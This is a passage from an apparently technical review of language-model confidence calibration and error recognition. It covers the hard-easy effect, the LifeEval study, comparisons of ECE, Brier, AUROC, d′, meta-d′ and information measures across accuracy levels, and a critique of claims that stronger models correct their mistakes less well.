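Luck in the score is one of the two causes of the pattern in people, but it hardly affects a model's overall score in the code study. Each score is based on 29,300 questions, so its random error is only about 0.3 percentage points. Almost all of the pattern across the six models must therefore come from the other cause, confidence that changes too little with accuracy. Splitting the questions in half, the usual way to correct for luck, would change very little.

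A model's accuracy on a single programming language is measured less precisely than its overall accuracy because it rests on fewer questions. The study has 1,000 questions on Python but only 90 on Ceylon, and eight of the 37 languages have fewer than 250. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points with 1,000 questions and 5 points with 90. If a model's true accuracy varies between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of its scores is about 0.98 with 1,000 questions per language and 0.79 with 90.

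At that size, even a perfect judge can appear to have the bias. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always reports 75% confidence. On sets of 90 questions, it will often score near 70% by chance and look five points overconfident, or near 80% and look five points underconfident. Merkle proves this more generally and concludes that the pattern can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. The small sets in the code study are mostly for rare languages, where the paper reports the worst overconfidence. It would help to rank languages by accuracy on half the questions and measure overconfidence on the other half.

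### The hard-easy effect

The pattern within a single model matches what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering general-knowledge questions with two options were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets. The Dunning-Kruger pattern compares people of different ability on the same test, while the hard-easy effect compares tests of different difficulty for the same people. In both, confidence varies less than accuracy.

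Random error in confidence judgments can produce much of this pattern. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how researchers grouped the answers. The paper reproduced both results with a model in which each stated confidence is a true judgment plus random error.

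Of the answers that someone rates at 99% confidence, some have that rating only because the error happened to push it up, so fewer than 99% of these answers are right, and the person looks overconfident. On questions where the person really has a 99% chance of being right, error can raise the rating by at most one point but can lower it by many, so the average rating falls below 99%, and the person looks underconfident.

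Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated how much of the human effect remains after allowing for such artefacts. In 17 of their own datasets, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. After they corrected for the limits of the confidence scale and for chance variation in the scores, the fall was only 0.20 points, which wasn't clearly different from zero.

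They also compared 95 results from questions researchers had selected with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined topic, such as the populations of all countries. Average confidence was 73% on both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people looked overconfident mainly when researchers chose the questions, perhaps because they favoured tricky ones. Benchmark developers also choose their questions, often because current AI models get them wrong. A model's overconfidence on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect that choice.

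Language models show the hard-easy effect too. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o got 96% of college biology questions right, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4 points. It got 35% of expert chemistry questions right, with a calibration error of 48.5 points. All three models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does.

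Xu and colleagues then showed the models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer, without having them answer in the same prompt. GPT-4o's calibration error, averaged over nine subjects, fell from 23 points to 13. (The paper reports a bigger improvement because its column of averages seems to swap GPT-4o's figures with Claude's.) Asking this way improves the model's forecast of its total score, which is a separate skill from identifying which answers are wrong.

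### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study of 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and specified their main analyses in advance. One of the researchers, Don Moore, had written an influential account of the human effect with Paul Healy, *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008). Michael and colleagues call the hard-easy effect in AI a new finding, although Xu and colleagues had reported it the year before.

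Across all the questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions, as the averages for four of the question sets make clear:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
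| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

With only the last two sets, the researchers would have concluded that language models are underconfident.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models got at least 95% of the puzzles right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Llama 3.1 70B was right 38% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, while OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%. The same puzzles were hard for Llama and easy for o3, so the results show both a hard-easy effect and a Dunning-Kruger pattern.

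The same thing may explain an earlier result by Bingbing Wen and colleagues. As *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* summarises it, larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were always overconfident. Small models may never be accurate enough to be underconfident. In Michael and colleagues' study, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the only one overconfident on both easy sets, and it was also the least accurate on both.

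### LifeEval

Trivia and logic puzzles differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote a test, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives its confidence that the guess is within five years. Other questions vary the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

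The US government's life tables give the chance of dying at each age for people who reach it. From these the researchers calculated the true probability that a guess is right. If the model guesses 78 with a margin of five years, then

true probability = sum, over every age from 73 to 83, of (chance of reaching that age) × (chance of dying at that age).

This is better than marking a guess right or wrong because it removes luck from each score. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The subject and wording were the same in both cases, so this is a clear hard-easy effect.

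LifeEval also avoids the main problem with the code study, that a strong model can look less overconfident just by getting more answers right. The best possible guesses on LifeEval would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, and the other, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.4%. The differences in overconfidence therefore come almost entirely from the confidence the models report.

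The researchers measured difficulty as 100% minus the best achievable probability, and calculated how much overconfidence rose with each point of difficulty. A slope of 0 is ideal, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Type | Average true probability | Average confidence | Difficulty slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
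| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better, with an average slope of 0.17 compared with 0.73 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. A model's average overconfidence is a poor guide to its slope. GPT-4o was overconfident by five points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by ten, but GPT-4o's slope was three times as steep.

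Most of the reasoning models were also newer, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from reasoning. The best comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 (slope 0.78) and DeepSeek-R1 (slope 0.05), which DeepSeek trained from the same base model.

Some models had probably memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' explanations, and it found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Memorisation could explain much of those models' success. It is less likely to explain the results of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which almost never showed strong signs of it. Among answers without any sign of memorisation, these two models had slopes of 0.18 and 0.26, still well below GPT-4o's 0.60.

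### From hard questions to wrong answers

LifeEval is good evidence that some of the stronger models adjust their confidence sensibly when a question is visibly hard. It can't test whether they notice that a particular answer is wrong, which is a different skill. If a model guesses that a man will die at 78, it can't find a mistake by rereading the guess, because the same guess will be right for some men and wrong for others.

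The margin in each question also reveals how hard it is. Suppose a model ignored its own guess and gave low confidence whenever the margin was one year and high confidence whenever it was 20. Its discrimination, calculated from the average probabilities on those two kinds of question, would be about 91%, far better than the 70% to 85% typical of factual questions. A high score on a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions may mean only that the model can tell the two kinds apart.

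*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. The models rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success rate. Adding a misleading detail to a problem hurt performance most on problems the model had rated as easy.

Another part of Michael and colleagues' study comes closer to testing error recognition. They showed each model 1,790 answers to questions about short passages, nearly half of them deliberately false, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 96%, although only 52% of the answers were right. Even if it gave every right answer 100%, its average for the false ones must have been at least 91%, so it missed most of the errors at any ordinary cut-off. The average for o3 was 54%, close to the share that were right. It could have reached that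 average by spotting every false answer or by giving every answer 54%.

Models can differ widely in average confidence even when their confidence doesn't help identify their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. Stated confidence depended mainly on which model gave the answer, since some models were consistently much more confident than others. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the answer was wrong.

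## Measures of error recognition and how they move when accuracy rises

Most measures of error recognition change when a model gets more questions right, even if it is no better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, suppose a model flags 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and gives all flagged answers the same low confidence and all others the same high confidence. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 98% and nothing else changes, any change in a measure comes from accuracy alone.

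### Calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

When the imagined model is 70% accurate, 85% of its unflagged answers and 16% of its flagged ones are right. If it states those percentages as its confidence, its ECE is zero. At 98% accuracy, 99% of its unflagged answers and 80% of its flagged ones are right. If it still stated 85% and 16%, its ECE would be about 17 points. An overconfident model's ECE would instead fall as accuracy rose, as GPT-5.6-sol's did when Sánchez gave it easier questions. A rise or fall in ECE is therefore poor evidence about error recognition.

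The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It has three parts:

Brier score = calibration part − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence sorts answers well. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which has nothing to do with confidence. For the imagined model:

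| | 70% accurate | 98% accurate, old confidences | 98% accurate, corrected confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.0446 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0790 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.1310 | 0.0622 | 0.0176 |

The Brier score halves in the second column, even though calibration is much worse and the model flags the same share of its errors. Resolution, the component of the score closest to discrimination, falls by 97% because when nearly every answer is right, the accuracy at any frequently used confidence level must be close to the average.

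In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) avoid ECE and the Brier score because both treat stated confidence as a true probability, and models often give numbers that are too high but still rank their answers usefully.

### Flag rates and the threshold

A model's flag rate depends on how well it tells right from wrong and on how much doubt it needs before it flags an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two:

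d′ = z(flag rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. If the model's doubt about its right answers follows one bell curve and its doubt about its wrong answers follows another of equal width, then d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centers, and moving the threshold doesn't change it.

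A model with a flag rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 1.68. If its flag rate drops to 50% and its false-alarm rate to 5%, its d′ is 1.64. It now misses half of its errors instead of a fifth because it flags answers less readily, but it distinguishes errors from correct answers almost as well as before.

Li's comparison of DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-3.5 lacks false-alarm rates, so the models may differ mainly in how readily they flag any solution as wrong. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions and DeepSeek-Chat flagged 57%. If they also flagged 20% and 6% of their right solutions, respectively, they would have about the same d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes its wrong solutions from its right ones.

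A well-calibrated model should in fact become more reluctant as it improves. Suppose it flags an answer only when the answer is more likely wrong than right, which is a natural way to respond to the question "Is this correct?" As errors become rarer, it takes stronger signs of trouble to push the chance of an error above 50%. With d′ fixed at 1.65, this rule gives:

| Accuracy | Flag rate | False-alarm rate |
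|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 9% |
| 90% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 98% | 6% | 0.07% |

The flag rate falls by 90% with no loss of discrimination or calibration. Real models may not follow such a rule, but one would expect a sensible model's flag rate to fall as the model gets better at the task.

This doesn't explain every drop. Of the two invented models from the beginning of the report, the weaker had a flag rate of 60% and the stronger 40%, both with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their d′ values are 1.90 and 1.39, so the stronger model really is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

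### How many of the flags are right

Users often judge a model's flags by how many of them turn out to be justified. That share, which statisticians call precision, depends heavily on how common errors are:

share of flags that are right = (flag rate × share wrong) ÷ (flag rate × share wrong + false-alarm rate × share right).

The imagined model flags 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. When 30% of its answers are wrong, it flags 18 wrong answers and 3.5 right ones out of every 100, so 84% of its flags are correct. When 2% are wrong, it flags 1.2 wrong answers and 4.9 right ones, so only 20% of its flags are correct. The improved model's flags seem random to a user, yet the share of unflagged answers that are wrong has dropped from 15% to under 1%.

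*ChainUQ* (2026) describes the area under a precision-recall curve as particularly informative when right and wrong answers are very unequal in number. The curve plots precision against the share of target answers found as the confidence cut-off changes. The area may be useful for comparing two confidence signals from one model, but it is a poor way to compare models with different accuracy, because it depends on how common the target answers are. If the target is right answers, a meaningless confidence signal gives an area of about 0.70 for a 70% accurate model and 0.98 for a 98% accurate one. If the target is errors, the areas are about 0.30 and 0.02.

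### AUROC and dropping doubtful answers

Researchers call the discrimination score described earlier AUROC, and usually write it as a number from 0 to 1, so guessing scores 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the flag rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves.)

AUROC = chance(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × chance(both have the same confidence).

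The imagined model has an AUROC of 0.775 at both levels of accuracy, because the calculation draws one right and one wrong answer regardless of how many there are of each. This makes AUROC much safer than the measures above for comparing a weak model with a strong one.

One practical weakness of AUROC is that models often use only a few confidence levels, which produces many ties. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that three round numbers made up more than 78% of the confidences on a 0–100 scale in Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026). If a newer model gives 100 to answers that an older one would have spread between 90 and 100, its AUROC can fall because it uses the scale more coarsely.

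AUROC also covers cut-offs that nobody would use, such as one that flags most of the right answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) therefore adds a partial AUROC, limited to false-alarm rates of up to 20%. AUROC is harder to estimate precisely for strong models because they make few errors. A model that is 98% accurate makes about ten mistakes on 500 questions, and an AUROC of 0.80 based on ten mistakes has a margin of error of about ±0.13.

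Researchers also measure how much accuracy improves when a model withholds its least confident answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to sort answers by confidence, discard the most doubtful ones step by step, and plot the accuracy of those that remain. At any point on that curve,

gain = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

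If the imagined model withholds its flagged answers, its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 points. After the model improves, withholding them raises accuracy from 98% to 99.1%, a gain of about one point, and the gain could not have exceeded two. The area under the whole curve has the opposite problem, because it rises with accuracy even when confidence is meaningless. Withholding removes 60% of the model's errors both before and after it improves. That share and the number of right answers lost are more useful for comparison.

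These problems mostly disappear when accuracy doesn't change. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state confidences that matched how consistently it gave the same answer and how often answers with that consistency were right. On a set of school maths problems, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 75 points to 4. Its accuracy across the three test sets barely changed, so greater accuracy can't explain the improvement. Two models may therefore also differ in AUROC because one was better trained to report confidence.

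### Mixing easy and hard questions

AUROC doesn't depend on the number of errors, but it does depend on the mix of questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers each of two questions ten times. It gets the first question right nine times and the second once. Its certainty is one for all ten answers to the first question and zero for all ten answers to the second.

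Ten of the 20 answers are right and ten are wrong, which makes 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher certainty in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the wrong answer has the higher certainty in one. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.9. For either question alone it is 0.5, because every answer to that question has the same certainty. The certainty scores therefore distinguish the harder question from the easier one but do not show which answers to a question are wrong.

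Zhou and colleagues tested how far this applies to real models. They had five open models answer each of 258 questions many times, with 60 questions from a maths competition and the rest from a graduate-level science test. They measured certainty in four ways, all based on token probabilities. The most successful measure was the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely token and the 20th most likely, averaged over the response.

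With that measure, the AUROC for right and wrong responses to the same question averaged 0.615. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it was 0.529, hardly better than guessing. To test whether certainty tracked difficulty, the researchers paired questions that a model got right at different rates and checked how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average certainty. The result was 0.740. In all 60 combinations of model, test and measure, certainty was a better guide to differences between questions than to differences between answers to the same question, though the gap was statistically clear in only 34.

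The AUROC is only 0.583 when each right response is compared with wrong responses to the same question. Pooling all the responses gives 0.799, which would look like good error recognition, but about 99% of the right–wrong pairs in the pool come from different questions. Most benchmark studies record one answer per question, so every pair in their AUROC comes from different questions.

Part of the gap arises because the two scores cover different questions. The researchers can calculate a same-question AUROC only when a model gets a question right at least once and wrong at least once. When they limited both scores to such questions, the score for comparing different questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the same-question score was no longer statistically clear. The signal's position in the response is better evidence that the two abilities differ. Certainty over the first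 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as certainty over longer stretches, but it was almost useless for separating right from wrong responses to the same question. The information needed for that was concentrated near the end of the response, where the model settles on an answer.

A pooled AUROC can therefore fall as a model improves, even if nothing changes in its ability to spot a bad answer. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model is confident on the easy questions and doubtful on the hard ones, but can't tell right from wrong within either group:

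| | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 90% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Stronger model | 98% | 90% | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The stronger model can still distinguish hard questions from easy ones, but this helps less in finding its errors because it now answers most of the hard questions correctly.

AUROC also varies by subject. For the three reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.57 on law questions and 0.79 on business and engineering. Comparing two models therefore requires testing both on the same questions, preferably with separate results for each subject and level of difficulty.

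### Meta-d′ and two-choice tests

Psychologists also object that AUROC usually rises when people do better at a task. McIntosh and colleagues had to allow for this link in their puzzle experiment. Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014) gives the extreme case of someone who guesses on every question of a two-choice test and so can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however good their insight.

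In the standard bell-curve model of a two-choice test, a person who uses all the available evidence to judge their answers has an AUROC of 0.67 at 70% accuracy and 0.86 at 90%. AUROC therefore rises with accuracy even when the person is no better at using the evidence to judge their answers.

Meta-d′ is a way to correct for this. In a two-choice test, d′ measures how well someone performs the task itself, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. (The formula is the same as before, with "says positive when the review is positive" in place of the flag rate and "says positive when it is negative" in place of the false-alarm rate.) Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce the confidence ratings the person actually gave. The ratio of the two measures efficiency:

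M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′.

In theory, a value of 1 means that the person's confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind their answers. At 0.7, the ratings are as informative as those of someone whose ratings do reflect all their evidence but whose d′ is 30% lower.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 such measures using existing data from people doing visual tasks. To see how much each measure depends on task performance, Rahnev compared scores from easier and harder versions of the same tasks in three datasets with a total of 970 people. These are the average effects, in standard deviations, of making the task easier:

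| Measure | No correction | Divided by the expected value | Minus the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC | +2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Rank correlation of confidence with correctness | +2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Ordinary correlation of confidence with correctness | +1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | +1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

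All the uncorrected measures rose sharply on easier tasks. Dividing each measure by the value expected from a perfect judge removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected, and subtracting that value overcorrected more. Rahnev recommends the M-ratio as a good default.

When measures of error recognition aren't corrected for accuracy, higher accuracy tends to make models look better at recognising their errors, which is the opposite of the claim that stronger models recognise them less well. If a model's AUROC on a two-choice test fell as its accuracy rose, the usual link between the two couldn't explain the fall.

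In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that researchers should use meta-d′ for language models wherever possible. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: deciding whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

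Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had clearly different AUROCs on different tasks, but no clear differences in M-ratio. In one comparison, Mistral judging speech and writing had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek judging sentiment. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

This is a good reason to use the M-ratio on two-choice tests, especially when the models differ a lot in skill. But AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed in comparisons of models on the same task, which matter most here. Even on the missing-word task, where GPT-5's skill (d′) was more than twice that of the other two models, GPT-5 scored highest on both measures.

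The M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is low, and Rahnev advises keeping d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy. Results can also be unstable at very high accuracy, so Rahnev excluded people who scored above 95%, a level many current language models exceed on common benchmarks. Servajean and Servajean dealt with this by using 20,000 texts for the sentiment task, where d′ was above 3. Rahnev also warns that an M-ratio below 1 does not necessarily mean that information was lost between the answer and the confidence rating, since mixed difficulty levels and other features of a test can change the ratio too.

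### Why meta-d′ doesn't suit open-ended questions

Most studies of factual errors ask open-ended questions, for which the M-ratio isn't properly defined. A model asked who wrote a novel isn't choosing between two alternatives, so there is no d′ to divide by.

Researchers can still compute the ratio meta-d′/d′ by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives and counting high confidence as the response "right". But d′ then measures how well high and low confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, and meta-d′ measures how well the finer confidence levels do the same. Cacioli points out that because both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, the ratio will be close to 1 however informative the model's confidence is. Any departure from 1 reflects the shape of the confidence distributions, mainly whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong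 ones.

Sampling error can also move the forced ratio far from 1, as an earlier study by the same researcher probably shows. Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) ran one model, Llama 3 8B, on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one of them compressed to save memory. On arts questions, the M-ratio rose from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest. AUROC on those questions fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, and the subjects' AUROC ranking was the same in both formats. All the d′ values were below 1, so small changes in them caused large changes in the ratio. Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling open-ended answers in this way may break the assumptions behind meta-d′.

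### Mutual information

Some researchers instead measure how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Peter Dayan proposed this measure in 2023 in *Metacognitive Information Theory*:

information = H(correct) − H(correct, given confidence).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an accuracy of a, it is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), which is 1 bit when a model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right. The second term is the average entropy that remains once the confidence is known. The measure doesn't require bell curves or two-choice tests, so it works for open-ended questions.

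It also shrinks as accuracy rises, because there is less uncertainty to remove. The imagined model's confidence carries 0.26 bits at 70% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 98%. Dividing by H(correct) greatly reduces this drop, but the ratio still falls from 0.29 to 0.22. Cacioli used this ratio to compare four small models. It appeared to fall as accuracy rose, but after corrections to the grading, this tendency weakened on one question set and vanished on another.

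Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, simulated two-choice tests at accuracies from 60% to 90%, and found that the highest possible value of every existing measure they tried depended on accuracy. They propose placing the result between the lowest and highest values possible at that accuracy:

relative metainformation = (information − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum).

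For this measure, information means how much the answer and its confidence together reveal about the correct choice. At 70% accuracy, this information is 0.12 bits if every answer has the same confidence. The maximum is 0.40 bits, for someone who either knows the answer for certain or guesses blindly. The worked example has 0.26 bits, halfway between the two, so its score is 0.50. The same data have an M-ratio of 1.8, which would suggest better-than-perfect insight. The M-ratio assumes that evidence varies smoothly along a bell curve, but people often either know a fact or don't.

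Relative metainformation runs from 0 to 1, which makes scores at different accuracies easier to compare. Meyen and colleagues still advise reading it alongside accuracy, because errors in estimating one affect the other. Their limits also assume that nobody gives an answer they think is less likely than an alternative. Language models sometimes give such answers, and on an open-ended question even the best answer may have less than a 50% chance of being right.

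### Which measures allow a comparison

The middle column shows how each measure changes when accuracy rises but the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones stays the same. For the measures designed for two-choice tests, the ability stays the same if the model uses the same share of the available evidence.

| Measure | Effect of higher accuracy | Can it compare models of different accuracy? |
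|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Rises or falls, depending on the model's bias | No |
| Brier score | Usually falls | No |
| Flag rate | Falls if the model flags only answers it thinks are probably wrong | Only at the same false-alarm rate |
| d′ from flag and false-alarm rates | None | Yes, if the two bell curves are about equally wide |
| Share of flags that are right | Falls | No |
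| Accuracy gained by dropping answers | Usually falls | No |
| AUROC, open-ended questions | None, unless the mix of difficulty among right and wrong answers changes | Yes, with the same questions, enough errors and separate results by difficulty |
| AUROC, two-choice questions | Rises | Only with a correction for task performance |
| M-ratio, two-choice questions | Little | Yes, if d′ is above 1 and there are enough errors |
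| M-ratio, open-ended questions | Not defined | No |
| Mutual information | Usually falls | No |
| Mutual information divided by H(correct) | Can still change | Only roughly |
| Relative metainformation, two-choice questions | Its range stays between 0 and 1 | Yes, alongside accuracy |

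## Why a stronger model's remaining errors are a harder set

A model can also seem to get worse at recognising its errors because the errors have changed. As it improves, it stops making some kinds of mistake before others, and the ones that remain may be the hardest to notice.

Li argues that stronger models are worse at correcting their own mistakes, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. When the three models tried to correct their wrong answers to the 500 maths problems, DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, fixed 5 of 30 (17%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li's "error depth hypothesis" is that weaker models make many shallow errors, which they can fix on a second look, while stronger models make a few deep errors that are harder to fix.

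### The case for deeper errors

Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount and the question asks for the original price, which is £50. A model that correctly sets up 40 ÷ 0.8 but writes £55 has made a slip, and will probably notice if it repeats the division. A model that adds 20% of £40 and answers £48 has misunderstood the problem. Its arithmetic is correct, so it can check every line and find nothing wrong.

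*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model can't find an error in its plan by checking its own steps. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives some support from a different task, in which models had to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred. Calculation and unit-conversion mistakes didn't show this pattern.

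Li's own data fit the idea too. Of GPT-3.5's errors, 62% were labeled as calculation errors, compared with only 22% of DeepSeek's. The other 78% of DeepSeek's errors came from faulty logic or from setting up the problem wrongly.

In one version of Li's experiment, the models could check and re-solve each problem up to three times. GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Haiku 61%, while DeepSeek fixed only 20%.

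### Problems with the evidence

The difference in correction rates could easily be chance. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while the two weaker models together fixed 88 of 316 (28%). If DeepSeek's true rate were also 28%, it would still fix five or fewer out of 30 about one time in eight. A chi-squared test comparing DeepSeek with the other two gives a p-value of about 0.19, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.28.

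The order of the models also reverses in another part of the experiment. Li asked each model where its mistake was and then gave it that location as a hint. DeepSeek now fixed 27% of its errors, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Haiku. The paper's abstract reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek did better with them. (This difference could be chance as well.)

The share of errors that models flagged neither rose nor fell consistently with their accuracy. Haiku flagged the smallest share of its errors (10%) but fixed the largest share. Li attributes these fixes to Haiku solving the problem again and happening to get it right.

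Solving the problems again explains much of the three-round result, which chance can't explain. If GPT-3.5 had three independent tries at each error, with its single-try success rate of 27%, it would fix 61% of them. The same calculation for Haiku gives 64%. Both figures are close to the actual results, so the weaker models could have scored this high without recognising their errors. For DeepSeek the calculation gives 42%, twice the actual figure, so it tended to fail on the same problems each time. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix. It doesn't show that DeepSeek is worse at recognising a given error, and a problem with a wrong recorded answer would also produce repeated failures.

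The labels for error types are weak evidence, because each model labelled its own mistakes and can't report a misreading it hasn't detected. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on the same collection of problems that Li used, GPT-3.5 often classified other kinds of error as calculation errors. GPT-3.5's 62% may partly reflect this misclassification.

The percentages for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) are also impossible with 30 errors. They match four, three and two errors out of nine, or a multiple of nine, so Li probably had labels for only some of the errors. By these labels, a much smaller share of Haiku's errors than of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors (37% compared with 62%), so Haiku's errors should have been harder to fix, but it fixed slightly more of them than GPT-3.5 did.

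Calculation errors aren't necessarily shallow either. In the 2024 study, they were the hardest type for models to identify and correct, with an average success rate of 26%, compared with 46% for the easiest type. Those errors were artificial, though, and may differ from the ones models make naturally.

Some of the weaker models' corrections may have fixed the format of an answer rather than the reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that this kind of repair accounts for most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters. If a grader rejects a right answer because of its format, the model can truthfully say the answer is correct, reformat it, and get credit for fixing an error. That would fit Haiku's odd combination of scores, but Li gives no figures on format.

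The three models also worked on different problems, since each had to fix only the ones it had failed. Comparing them on the 30 problems that DeepSeek failed would be more informative. GPT-3.5 might well have fixed few of its errors on those.

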